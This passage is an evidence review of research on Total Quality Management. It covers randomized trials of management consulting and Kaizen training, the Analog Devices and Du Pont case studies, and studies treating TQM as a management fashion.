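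The trial also suggests that selection can make a quality programme look less effective than it is, the opposite of what seems to have happened in the comparisons of ISO 9000 certificate holders with other firms. When the researchers ignored the random draw and compared changes in practices with changes in quality, each extra percentage point of practices adopted went with about 0.6 per cent fewer defects. The figure was about 2 per cent when they used only the changes in practices that the programme had caused. According to the consultants, plants with worsening quality were often the keenest to adopt the new practices, which would make the practices look less effective in the first comparison. The second estimate is imprecise, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

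### The labour that went into mending

Checking and repair was the last of four stages of production in these plants, and repair took up 18.7 per cent of all labour. Bloom and colleagues assumed that mending hours would fall in proportion to defects, since workers mend each defect separately. With labour accounting for 58 per cent of the value the plants added, the gain in productivity from less mending would be:

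0.32 × 0.187 × 0.58 = 0.035, or 3.5 per cent

The saving on repair is an estimate, because the researchers did not count the menders again after the programme. They thought a firm would need a few months to reduce the number of menders. They also gave no separate figure for checking, so the saving is not evidence that the plants inspected less.

In money, mending mattered less than its share of the workforce suggests. The 2011 paper breaks down the estimated gain in annual profit for a typical firm:

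| Source of extra profit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Less labour for mending | $13,000 |
| Less spoiled cloth | $96,000 |
| Smaller stocks of yarn | $8,000 |
| More output | $121,000 |

Menders earned about 72 cents an hour. Some economists had argued that firms in poor countries were right to neglect quality control because low wages make defects cheap to repair. These figures support the claim that repair is cheap, but about 5 per cent of the cloth had defects that workers had to cut out or could not mend, and the firm destroyed that cloth or sold it at a discount.

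### What was left in 2017

Bloom and colleagues returned to the firms in 2017, about nine years after the programme began. The treatment plants had gone from using 25 per cent of the 38 practices to 60 per cent, then fallen back to 46 per cent. The control plants had gone from 28 to 40 per cent, then fallen back to 32 per cent. After adjusting for where each plant started, the gap between the groups was about 20 percentage points, the same as in 2011.

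Some practices were more likely to last than others. The figures below cover all the treatment firms' plants, including those the consultants had not advised.

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record defects by type | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| Have a system for grading cloth | 55% | 85% | 100% |
| Carry out preventive maintenance | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Hold daily meetings on production efficiency | 5% | 70% | 80% |
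| Monitor defects daily | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Analyse defects and plan action | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Hold daily meetings on defects and grading | 15% | 75% | 30% |

Managers kept up the records and maintenance, but many stopped discussing defects every day. Perhaps they had removed the main causes and had less to discuss, or had gone back to recording defects without doing much about them. Bloom and colleagues did not measure defects again, so the long-run effect on quality is unknown.

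When a treatment plant dropped a practice, the reason in well over half of the cases was a change of plant manager. Another reason was that directors had become too busy with other business. No treatment plant had kept improving its score after 2011, contrary to the hopes of advocates of continuous improvement. But owners had copied many of the practices to plants that the consultants never advised, which suggests that they thought the practices were useful. By 2017 those plants were using about as many practices as the plants in the trial.

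The follow-up had a small budget, so its evidence on performance is thinner. Treatment firms had 51 per cent more looms per employee than if they had followed the same path as the controls. From this, Bloom and colleagues estimated a 35 per cent gain in labour productivity, using the relationship between looms and output in a survey of local textile firms. They also estimated that employment fell by almost a quarter relative to the controls, though this was not statistically significant. They suggest that firms needed fewer people to mend cloth and that each worker could look after more looms. Treatment firms had also hired more consultants of their own since 2011, so some of the long-run gain may have come from later advice.

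### Kaizen training in small firms

Kaizen is a Japanese approach in which owners and workers continually look for small improvements, such as removing a wasted movement or clearing out stock that no longer sells. Teaching it costs far less than months of consulting, so researchers have been able to test it on more firms.

Higuchi, Nam and Sonobe (2015), in *Sustained Impacts of Kaizen Training*, worked with 316 small and medium firms in two industrial villages near Hanoi, one making rolled steel and the other knitwear. They drew lots to invite firms to three weeks of classes, two or three days of coaching in their own workshops, both, or neither. Two years later, the training still had a measurable effect on management in both villages, but it increased value added (sales minus the cost of materials and similar inputs) in only one. Higuchi and colleagues thought the most useful lesson was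 how to reduce dead stock.

The lack of a detected effect in the other village is weak evidence that training failed there. The researchers calculated that they would have needed over a thousand firms to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in business performance. Many invited owners also stayed away, and in the steel village only 41 of the 108 invited firms attended enough classes to earn a certificate.

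Low attendance makes researchers choose between a biased estimate and an imprecise one. If they compare only the firms that attended with the controls, the selection effect returns, because the owners decided whether to go. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited keeps the groups random but dilutes the effect. With 38 per cent attendance, a 10 per cent gain among firms that attended would appear as 3.8 per cent across the invited group, assuming the others gained nothing. Dividing by 0.38 recovers the 10 per cent but also makes the margin of error more than two and a half times as wide.

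*Short and Longer Run Impacts of Kaizen Management Training* (Higuchi and Sonobe, 2016) studied 114 garment makers in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, with an average of four workers each. Attendance was much better in this trial, and 45 of the 50 invited firms in the analysis took part in the classes. Shortly after the training, management had improved but sales and value added had not changed significantly. After three years, firms that had received both classes and workshop visits had significantly higher value added. A study that ended after one year, as many do, would have missed this gain.

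Higuchi and Sonobe attribute the delay to trial and error. Owners first adopted many of the practices they had learned, then kept those that suited them, and only later invested. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises the published version of the trial, adds that firms offered workshop visits did not adopt more practices on average but did better business later. If so, counting practices is a poor way to measure how well a firm has taken up a programme. The trial-and-error explanation fits the data, but the researchers tested several kinds of training at several dates, and with so many comparisons one or two can look significant by chance.

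Random assignment also can't stop owners in the control group from talking to owners who were trained. Owners in the Tanzanian control group had discussed Kaizen with an average of 23 other owners in the sample, and their management improved too. If they learned something useful from the trained firms, the trial understates the benefit of training.

### Which firms the results apply to

At the start, the Indian plants used only about a quarter of the 38 practices, most of which are routine in American, European and Japanese factories. Many owners thought they had no need to record defects systematically because their cloth was as good as their local competitors'. A firm that already reviews its defects every morning would probably gain much less from the same advice.

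The help was also unusually generous. The firms paid nothing for consulting that Bloom and colleagues valued at about $250,000 at market rates, yet 49 of the 66 firms offered it did not take part. The average effect on the 17 volunteers may differ from the effect on firms that were too suspicious or too busy to join. The Tanzanian training cost far less, but its benefits took longer to appear. The Innovation Growth Lab estimated its cost at about $2,000 per firm for the classes and another $2,000 for the visits.

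The consultants and the Kaizen trainers each taught many practices together, so the trials can't isolate the effect of any one practice. The researchers also didn't assign some firms to inspect less than others. Inspection in the Indian treatment plants became more formal during the programme. The share with a system for grading cloth rose from 57 to 93 per cent, and the share that displayed written procedures for quality supervisors and checkers rose from zero to 71 per cent. Besides using the checkers' findings to sort and mend cloth, managers began using them to decide which looms to repair. That is close to what Deming recommended, but it depends on someone continuing to look for defects. Without checkers, managers would have had much less to discuss at their daily meetings.

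## Case studies of why the same programme succeeds or fails

The Indian weaving firms all got the same advice from the same consultants, but nine years later some plants still used practices that others had dropped. The usual explanation from managers and consultants, that TQM works when implemented well, is of little use unless they also explain what goes wrong when it fails. Case studies can help because researchers who follow a firm closely see decisions that never appear in its accounts, though a few cases can't show how common each kind of failure is.

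### Analog Devices

Analog Devices, an American maker of integrated circuits, began TQM in 1987. Its factories improved enormously, but its profits collapsed. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) reconstructs what happened from interviews, company data and a computer simulation of the firm.

Until the early 1980s the company's sales had grown by an average of 27 per cent a year. It then missed its five-year goals, and its founder, Ray Stata, blamed its management rather than the economy. He hired a quality consultant, Art Schneiderman, gave him the same rank as the heads of engineering and sales, and linked quality targets to incentives.

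Schneiderman set the targets using a pattern he had seen in many firms. A team that keeps working on a problem tends to remove a constant fraction of the remaining defects each month, so defects have a half-life:

monthly rate of improvement = improvement per attempt × attempts per month

half-life in months = 0.69 ÷ monthly rate of improvement

A team working on one machine can try a change and see the result quickly, so the half-life is a few months. Product development involves many departments and slow experiments, and its half-life is a few years. After three years, a process with a half-life of nine months has one sixteenth of its original defects, while a process with a half-life of three years still has half of them.

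The factory results were impressive, at least until 1990:

| Measure | Start of programme | July 1990 | July 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per million products shipped | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Average yield | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| Deliveries on time | 70% | 96% | 89% |
| Manufacturing time | 15 weeks | 8 weeks | not given |

Manufacturing improved, since yield, the share of chips that work, rose from 26% to 51% by 1990. Stricter testing alone could have reduced the defects in shipped products, but it would not have raised yield. The factories made nearly three bad chips for every good one at the start (74 ÷ 26) and about one by 1990 (49 ÷ 51). If the tests had missed the same share of bad chips as before, shipped defects would have fallen to about a third of their old level. They fell to a tenth, so testing probably improved too, or the company removed the kinds of defect that tests tend to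 miss. Even in 1990 about half the chips failed, and Analog still relied on testing to keep them from customers.

Meanwhile, operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990. The share price fell from $18.75 in 1987 to $6.25 in 1990. Measured from July 1987, shortly before that year's stock market crash, it fell from $24 to about $6. In 1990 the company made its first layoffs, which cut its worldwide workforce by nearly 12 per cent, and moved about 150 other manufacturing jobs to the Philippines and Taiwan.

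Some of this had little to do with TQM. The semiconductor industry went into recession in about 1989. Analog also took an $18 million restructuring charge, which would explain much of the fall in operating income if the 1990 figure includes it. But Sterman and colleagues point out that Analog did worse than its industry in revenue growth, profit and net worth from 1987 to 1990.

### How better factories led to lower profits

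When yield doubles, the same silicon wafers produce about twice as many working chips. Schneiderman said Analog had expected to spend about $100 million on a new wafer plant that it no longer needed. But the company needed customers for the extra chips, and demand grew mainly through new products. Sales of a typical new product roughly doubled each year at first and levelled off after six to eight years.

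Product development had not become noticeably faster. Managers wanted early successes to win over sceptics, so they gave most of their support to the factories, where results came quickly. The factories then improved further and attracted still more support. Stata admitted that many engineers thought the quality programme was "crap". Analog's competitors were improving too, so its better quality won it little market share and customers received most of the benefit.

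Sterman and colleagues give a simple condition for avoiding layoffs:

growth in output per worker ≤ growth in sales + share of workers who leave each year

In the boom years, sales grew by 27 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent of workers left each year, so productivity could rise by about 40 per cent without creating surplus staff. By the late 1980s, sales growth was below 10 per cent and fewer than 5 per cent of workers were leaving, which lowered that limit to less than 15 per cent. Firms often turn to TQM when sales are weak, which is also when they are least able to absorb a rise in productivity.

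Pricing made matters worse. Analog set its prices by adding a standard markup to production costs, and the markup had to cover research, sales and administration as well as profit. Between 1985 and 1989 production costs fell much faster than these indirect costs. The next table sets the 1985 production cost of one unit at $100 and derives the other amounts from the markup and the percentage changes that Sterman and colleagues report.

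| Per unit sold | 1985 | 1989 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $215 | $178 | −17% |
| Production cost | $100 | $84 | −16% |
| Indirect costs | $87 | $79 | −9% |
| Operating income | $28 | $15 | about −45% |

Analog cut its prices by more than it saved in production. To keep its 1985 profit margin, it would have had to charge about $187, only 5 per cent more than it did.

As earnings fell, investment analysts criticised the company for poor cost control. The low share price made a takeover more likely, and managers responded by cutting costs and jobs. Employees then had a reason to fear further improvement, and Schneiderman recalled that TQM "stalled" after the layoffs. Analog was first on Hewlett-Packard's list of its ten best suppliers in 1989, but he said it was second on the list of the ten worst after 1991.

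Sterman and colleagues used their simulation to test other choices Analog could have made. In the simulation, a markup 5 per cent higher would have raised operating profit and the share price in 1991 by more than 50 per cent and avoided layoffs. A promise never to lay anyone off would have reduced profits at first but increased them by 1993. Without TQM, revenue would have been more than 80 per cent lower by the beginning of 1991, because competitors improved and Analog would not have.

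The last result depends on how fast competitors would have adopted TQM, which the researchers had to assume. They also had no numerical data on employees' commitment to TQM, which was an important part of the model. The simulation reproduced the company's history well, but they had built it to explain that history. A better sign is that it produced a recovery and a second wave of quality work, this time focused on product development, before the researchers had evidence of either. By May 1993 the share price was back to about $20, helped by a modest economic recovery and the purchase of a competitor.

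Other firms may also have improved their quality without improving their finances, as Analog did. Sterman and colleagues cite a 1991 US General Accounting Office study of 20 Baldrige finalists, which found substantial gains in quality but negligible gains in return on assets and return on sales. This finding doesn't show that the other firms had Analog's problems with pricing and capacity.

### How repairs crowd out prevention

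Analog's programme succeeded at first and stalled later, but many programmes never succeed at all. Repenning and Sterman (2001) try to explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals and telecommunications.

A manager who needs more output can get people to work longer or improve the process. Twenty per cent more hours may bring 20 per cent more output, but only while the overtime lasts. Improving the process makes every later hour more productive, but it takes time from current work and the benefit is delayed. Cutting preventive work raises output at once, but machines, procedures and designs slowly deteriorate. A supervisor who skips maintenance may have months of good figures before the breakdowns begin.

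The following invented example shows how a small disturbance can grow. A crew has 100 hours a week. Production takes 70, and the crew divides the other 30 between repairs, which can't wait, and prevention, which can. Wear adds five hours of repairs to each following week, and every hour of prevention removes half an hour:

next week's repairs = this week's repairs + 5 − 0.5 × this week's prevention

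The crew can sustain 20 hours of repairs and 10 of prevention indefinitely. Suppose that in the first week a rush order takes four hours from prevention. The table compares this with a case where the manager instead postpones four hours of production to do more prevention.

| Week | Repairs after rush order | Prevention after rush order | Repairs after extra prevention | Prevention after extra prevention |
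|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 26.75 | 3.25 | 13.25 | 16.75 |
| 6 | 30.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 20.1 |

The rush order lasted one week, but by the sixth week the crew does no prevention and repairs are starting to take time from production. A real process would usually change more slowly, and its defects would not grow without limit. The manager could stop the decline by reserving ten hours a week for prevention. Repairs would then stay at 22 hours a week, and the crew would spend two fewer hours a week on production.

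Managers may not notice the decline, because they see output more clearly than how people spend their time. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who pressures each employee for six more hours of productive work a week. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that people had been slacking, although only a third of the gain came from extra effort. When output later falls, the obvious response is more pressure. People win promotion for rescuing late projects but have nothing to show for preventing a crisis, as a car company engineer complained in the remark that gave the article its title.

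The chemical company Du Pont provides some evidence that firms can escape this cycle. In 1991 it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game, in which players who increased planned maintenance saw costs rise before they fell. At plants that had introduced the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 per cent with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by only 5 per cent with each doubling, and maintenance costs rose by 7 per cent.

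Comparing plants within one company rules out differences in ownership and overall strategy as explanations. But Repenning and Sterman don't report that the plants in the programme were chosen at random, so those plants may have had more capable managers to begin with.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but its managers persisted because the game had prepared them for this. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team had known how to do this for eight years. This fits the theory that they had lacked time rather than knowledge, although BP had announced plans to close the refinery, which gave the remaining employees a strong reason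 to make savings.

### Success stories and what lay behind them

Managers deciding whether to adopt TQM mostly learn about it from other managers. In *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, Zbaracki (1998) used interviews, documents and observation to compare what people in five organisations said about TQM with what they did. The deliberately varied sample included government bodies and businesses that were at different stages of adoption and had different reasons for adopting TQM, according to *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, a summary of the study by the podcast Talking About Organizations.

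Zbaracki found that managers based their TQM programmes on success stories they had heard, then filtered their own experience into new success stories, so the public discussion of TQM became too optimistic. Organisations had a reason to hide their failures, because TQM made them look modern and competent to customers and others whose approval they needed. In some organisations, according to Talking About Organizations, workers had little idea what TQM was. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* adds that the statistical side of TQM intimidated some people. That would make it easier to keep the slogans and drop the techniques.

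This cycle can continue without anyone lying. If a firm runs ten improvement projects and two succeed, its managers can truthfully describe those two at a conference. A listener who assumes the two are typical will expect far too much of their own firm's projects, and will later face the awkward choice of admitting disappointment or describing only the best ones.

We can't tell from five organisations how widespread the filtering was. The gap between what people said and what they did also doesn't tell us whether the technical methods worked where people used them.

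### What firms that adopted TQM did

Hackman and Wageman (1995), in *Total Quality Management*, examined what three founders of the movement, Deming, Juran and Kaoru Ishikawa, meant by TQM in their writings. They also identified gaps in what researchers knew about its processes and results. Without a record of what a firm did, nobody can tell whether TQM failed there or was never tried.

Far more companies seem to have claimed to use TQM than practised it. Simard and Rice (2006), in *Managerial Information Behaviour*, report an estimate that 93 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had adopted some form of TQM by the early 1990s. Repenning and Sterman cite a study that found well-developed programmes in fewer than 10 per cent of the Fortune 1000. The figures cover different groups of large companies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Kolesar, a professor at Columbia University,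 thought that many American companies were really practising "partial quality management".

Firms tended to choose the parts of TQM that disrupted them least. The Systems Thinker's *TQM Implementation* criticises many for doing little more than introducing statistical tools on the production floor. Rosett and Rosett interviewed people at 15 firms whose teams had won or been finalists in a national quality competition. Even in this select group, problem-solving was about twice as common as giving employees more authority. A firm can set up a problem-solving team without changing who makes decisions. Rosett and Rosett attribute the difference to the higher cost of monitoring employees and changing the company when authority moves down.

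### When "it depends on implementation" can't be wrong

These differences in practice make it reasonable to say that results depend on implementation, but they also give advocates an excuse for any failure. The Systems Thinker asserts that "the problem is not that TQM methods don't work" and blames firms that don't recognise what the whole programme requires. MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice* describes the successful companies as wholeheartedly committed. Repenning and Sterman write that TQM has significant value "when used properly". Staw and Epstein (2000) raise the simpler possibility that the techniques themselves don't work.

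If people judge implementation by its results, no failure can count against TQM, because they will say that the profitable firms implemented it properly and the others didn't. Even an honest assessor who knows the results may be influenced by them. Suppose 100 firms adopt a programme that has no effect, and profits rise at 50 of them for other reasons. An assessor who knows which firms did well rates the programme "deep" at 35 of them and at 15 of the rest. Deep implementation will then seem to raise profits, because they rose at 70 per cent of the firms rated "deep" and only 30 per cent of the others.

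Analog's programme improved yield and delivery and reduced defects, so Sterman and colleagues argue that poor implementation can't explain the fall in profit. An advocate could reply that proper TQM would have included product development and pricing. But if implementation covers every decision that affects profit, the claim that TQM works when implemented well means only that well-managed firms do well.

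To make the claim testable, researchers would have to measure depth before they know the results. They could base the measure on the four principles of change that Hackman and Wageman identified in the founders' writings, as Simard and Rice summarise them. The checks in the second column are examples of how an assessor might apply them.

| Principle | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Focus on work processes | What share of recent projects changed a procedure, machine or design? |
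| Find the root causes of variation | For ten recurring defects chosen at random, did anyone identify and test a cause? |
| Use systematic data | Did the team record results before and after each change? |
| Keep learning and improving | How many planned hours of training and improvement work took place? |

A year after each firm began the programme, outside assessors who had not seen its accounts could score how deeply the firm had implemented it. Researchers would publish the scores and predict which firms would do better over the next three to five years, then follow every firm, including those that abandoned the programme. If firms with deep programmes did no better than the rest, differences in implementation would have failed to explain why the programme succeeds or fails. Baldrige examiners already score a firm's processes separately from its results, so a researcher with access to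 old scores could use the process scores of all applicants to predict their later performance.

A better result among the deep programmes could still be due to better managers. *Why Total Quality Management Programs Do Not Persist (2003)* attributes the differences between a company's units to the quality of each unit's management. Comparing units within a company would remove differences between companies, but not differences in management between units. Researchers would also need to vary the depth of the programme at random, for example by giving some adopters much more help than others.

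Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Easton and Jarrell found larger gains among more advanced adopters, but they relied on interviews with managers who may already have known how their firms were doing. The Du Pont comparison included plants without the programme, but it did not grade the other plants by how deeply they had implemented it. The survey of 229 hospitals used outside ratings of performance, but it did not measure implementation first and then follow the hospitals over time.

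The small trial in the Indian weaving plants came closest, because the researchers scored the plants against a fixed list of practices and randomly chose which ones got months of help adopting them. Defects fell in the plants that adopted more practices, which the scoring did not guarantee. The Tanzanian trial shows, though, that a count of practices can be a poor measure of how deeply a firm has adopted them.

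## TQM as a management fashion

Most large American companies seem to have said they practised TQM, but few had well-developed programmes, so managers probably had reasons for adopting it besides better products. Researchers who study management fashions have looked for those reasons. Their work helps explain why TQM spread so fast and then faded from the business press, but it does not prove that TQM never worked.

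### Why managers follow fashions

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a temporary, widely shared belief that a certain technique is at the forefront of rational management. A technique can therefore be a fashion whether or not it works.

According to Abrahamson, owners, employees and customers expect all managers to run their organisations rationally, but often nobody knows which goals matter most or which methods best achieve them. Managers can still look rational by using techniques that other people consider rational, and if they don't, they may lose the support of people the organisation depends on. Earlier theorists had already argued this, but Abrahamson adds that people also expect managers to keep finding better methods, so a technique that once looked advanced comes to look dated, even if it still works.

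Consulting firms, management gurus, business magazines and business schools compete to supply managers with new techniques. Someone, often a practising manager, invents a technique or rediscovers an old one. The suppliers pick the techniques they think managers will want, then argue in books and articles that managers have an urgent problem and that a particular technique is the best way to solve it. Some of these arguments rest on solid research, but others rest on little more than coincidence. One example is the argument for quality circles, groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve quality. Abrahamson's paraphrase of it is roughly that Japanese firms used quality circles during Japan's economic miracle, so American firms that use them will have a miracle too.

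Abrahamson thinks managers follow fashions partly because they have real problems to solve, such as customers who have become more sensitive to quality. They may also want to seem original without seeming odd, or to set their company apart from less admired ones. He predicts that fashions will be more frequent and shorter-lived in countries that expect constant progress from managers, and more numerous when managers' hopes have been disappointed. He also expects new fashions to tend to appear once less admired organisations have taken up the old ones.

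TQM's history fits the second prediction, since American interest grew while firms were losing markets to Japan. But managers who only wanted to fix a real quality problem would have become interested at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the boom came from the wish to look modern.

### Quality circles and the waves that followed

Quality circles reached American firms before TQM did, and most firms soon dropped them. Abrahamson cites a survey in which nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees said they had adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. Other researchers estimated that 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 adopted them in those years. By 1987, according to a third source, more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them. If the last two figures are right, fewer than 90 of about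 450 companies still had them in 1987.

Press coverage followed a similar path. The yearly number of articles on quality circles in a large business database rose rapidly in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back to its old level by 1986. Abrahamson also found that the volumes the International Association of Quality Circles published after its annual meetings grew thicker and then thinner.

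Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in a later paper also called *Management Fashion*, examined what people wrote about quality circles. The writing was enthusiastic, emotional and poorly reasoned while the technique was gaining popularity, then became calmer and more qualified as it lost popularity. Abrahamson and Fairchild call this "superstitious" learning, which means drawing lessons from results that one's own actions may not have caused.

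Many firms had adopted quality circles by 1982, before coverage peaked, so the most careful articles came too late to help them decide. The tone may have changed partly because later writers could draw on several years of experience, while early writers had few American results to discuss.

TQM was part of the next wave. *Crossing the management fashion border* (Jung and Lee, 2016) reports that applications for the Baldrige Award peaked in 1991 and that press coverage of TQM peaked in 1992. A rival approach, business process re-engineering, had appeared in 1990. TQM relied on employees at every level to help make gradual improvements, whereas in re-engineering senior managers redesigned whole processes at once around new information technology, often with large layoffs. Andersen Consulting reported $700 million in re-engineering sales worldwide in 1993. Press interest in re-engineering collapsed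 in the mid to late 1990s.

In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) list sixteen popular techniques, from management by objectives to employee empowerment, and see no steady growth of knowledge from one to the next. Their view may be too harsh, because some techniques built on earlier ones. Abrahamson, for example, suggests that quality circles prepared the way for other quality techniques.

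These waves may occur partly because the benefits are hard to measure. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* gives quality circles as an example of an innovation that firms are likely to copy from one another because they find its gains difficult to quantify. TQM's gains are also difficult to quantify, and even researchers with years of company accounts have struggled to measure them.

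### What large companies gained by following the fashion

Staw and Epstein tested whether popular techniques brought companies higher profits, a better reputation or higher pay for their chief executives. They studied the 100 largest American industrial companies for which they could get data on reputation or pay. They counted newspaper and magazine articles that linked each company with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They adjusted this count for the company's size in one measure and expressed it as a share of all articles about the company in another.

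To identify companies that really practised TQM, they used a list that Easton and Jarrell had compiled from interviews. It included 36 of the 100 companies. Easton and Jarrell had approached 207 companies that appeared to practise TQM, judging by evidence such as annual reports, job titles and awards. Fourteen declined to take part. More than a third of the other 193 didn't qualify, because 17 had no TQM system and 53 had made too little effort to count.

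Staw and Epstein measured financial performance by combining ROA with return on equity and return on sales. They measured reputation with *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, outside directors and financial analysts. The table compares TQM firms with the other firms in 1995, adjusting for each firm's standing in 1991. It converts their estimates to standard deviations, a measure of how much companies typically differ.

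| Outcome in 1995 | Estimated effect of TQM | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | +0.17 | −0.21 to +0.55 |
| Reputation | +0.40 | +0.12 to +0.68 |

Only the effect on reputation is statistically significant. It is as large as the effect of improving financial performance by about one and a half standard deviations. Companies that received more press coverage for popular techniques also gained in reputation, even after Staw and Epstein controlled for whether the companies practised TQM. Survey respondents rated companies associated with the techniques as more innovative and better managed, but not as more financially sound.

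Staw and Epstein conclude that these techniques bring admiration without better economic performance. The evidence for the gain in reputation is good. But the study is small, and its confidence interval for performance includes 0.40, so TQM may have helped finances as much as it helped reputation.

Most of the TQM firms had started their programmes in the late 1980s, so any improvement before 1991 was already part of the baseline. That may be why Easton and Jarrell, who followed firms from the launch of their programmes, did find gains. Staw and Epstein also compared the two groups' 1995 performance without adjusting for earlier performance, so that early gains would count. They again found no significant difference, but the TQM firms may have started out weaker, which could have hidden any gains.

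Companies with a larger share of their 1994 press coverage devoted to quality, teams and empowerment performed slightly worse in 1995 (a correlation of −0.23). Coverage in 1990, 1991 or 1992 did not predict any later change in performance. The techniques may therefore have done no harm. A company in trouble has good reason to start a quality programme and tell the press about it, which could explain the correlation.

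Some of the admiration may also have been deserved. Staw and Epstein controlled for profits but not for product quality. If a company made more reliable products but competition kept its profits down, executives in the same industry could reasonably admire it more.

Chief executives seem to have benefited personally from TQM. Staw and Epstein's correlations imply that those at TQM firms earned about $450,000 a year more in salary and bonuses than those at other firms, or about $300,000 more after allowing for company size. With further controls, the difference in 1995 pay was not statistically significant, but the difference in how much pay had risen since 1991 was. Press coverage of popular techniques predicted pay more consistently than TQM did. Neither had a significant effect on long-term pay such as share options, which companies usually tie more closely to results.

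A board that can't easily judge its chief executive's ability may take a modern programme as a sign of competence. The executive then has a reason to adopt the programme even if the company gains nothing. This incentive may not be limited to TQM. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that large companies investing in fashionable technology may also see their reputations and chief executives' pay rise the following year.

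### Early and late adopters among hospitals

If firms adopt a technique first to solve problems and later to look respectable, early and late adopters should use it differently. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) tested this in *Customization or Conformity*, using surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters adapted TQM to their own needs to become more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard programme, and gained legitimacy by doing so. According to Staw and Epstein, the researchers measured legitimacy by hospitals' ratings from a national accreditation organisation.

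The result fits Abrahamson's theory, but late adopters may have been sensible to conform. A hospital that fails to meet accreditation standards can suffer severely, so a better rating is worth having even if patient care stays the same. Staw and Epstein studied ordinary companies partly because hospitals had little choice but to follow accepted practice. The pattern may therefore be weaker where no outside body judges how an organisation is run.

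The two groups of hospitals may also have differed in ways unrelated to timing. An administrator who adopts a programme early probably has more interest in it, and perhaps more skilled staff, than one who adopts it after most neighbouring hospitals have. An administrator with those advantages might have adapted the programme successfully in any year.

Kennedy and Fiss (2009) also studied American hospitals' decisions about TQM in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*. They question such a sharp division between early and late adopters, arguing that economic and social considerations interact and that both groups respond to how they interpret the decision. A late adopter may want both a more efficient hospital and a better rating.

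### Who sold TQM

The kinds of firms that offered TQM consulting also changed over the cycle, according to David and Strang's *When fashion is fleeting* (2006). During the boom, they tended to be generalists with little connection to the technical side of quality work. After the boom, specialists in quality control made up a growing share of the market. *TQM Fades PDQ*, a news item in Governing, reports that the study calls the opportunists "fashion surfers".

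Many companies therefore bought TQM advice when it was least likely to come from an expert. If poor advice contributed to disappointing results, some failures from the boom years are better evidence about the consultants than about the methods. David and Strang studied who sold the advice, not how the clients fared, so this explanation remains untested.

From 1992 to 2004, Jung and Lee tracked whether American consulting firms that already sold TQM services added re-engineering. Firms with suitable skills, such as experience in information technology, were more likely to add it. The example of other consulting firms had more influence during the re-engineering boom than after it, when a firm's own skills mattered more.

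A boom can also happen without anyone misleading their customers. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, uses a computer model in which both firms and consultants copy whichever of their peers are performing best. Copiers often adopt practices that had nothing to do with the success, then drop them when another firm takes the lead.

### Does it matter that TQM was a fashion?

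A technique's popularity is very weak evidence of whether it works. Managers may adopt a useful method for bad reasons, such as wanting to impress the board, and it can still reduce defects. Magazines may stop writing about it because it is no longer news. Deming's advice about inspection became popular along with the rest of TQM, so neither TQM's boom nor its decline shows whether the advice is sound.

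A technique that helps every competitor can look useless, because comparing their profits doesn't show what they all gained. Staw and Epstein cite Robert Cole's argument that TQM contributed to a clear rise in the quality of American products. The gap between American and Japanese goods narrowed, as did the differences among American makers of cars and computer chips. Staw and Epstein accept that this could explain part of their result.

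Article counts also measure how often people use a name, and firms can keep a practice after its name goes out of style. Osayawe Ehigie and McAndrew (2005), in *Innovation, diffusion and adoption of total quality management (TQM)*, found that many organisations were still adopting TQM and that it was spreading to more countries, even though a graph of articles on it looks like the graph of a fad. Jung and Lee similarly found that TQM lasted longer as a practice than as a topic of discussion, and that some demand for TQM consulting continued into the mid-2000s.

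In *Fad, fashion and fit*, Dale, Elkjaer and colleagues (2001) try to distinguish techniques that last from those that don't. In their terms, a fad is a vaguely defined idea that quickly gains and loses enthusiasm. A fashion takes more effort, because the organisation changes how people behave, usually after a pilot project. A technique reaches "fit" when it has become part of normal work and the organisation has adapted its procedures, budgets and information systems to support it.

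Dale and colleagues reviewed published articles and judged re-engineering to be a fad and quality circles to be on the border between fad and fashion. They found statistical process control hard to classify. In this method, workers regularly measure a process to see whether its variation is normal or has a particular cause. It is decades older than TQM and became one of TQM's main tools. Dale and colleagues suggest that it may need less organisational change than quality circles, which often require firms to reward groups instead of individuals and give workers access to management information. Needing less change could help a method survive when the programme around it loses support.

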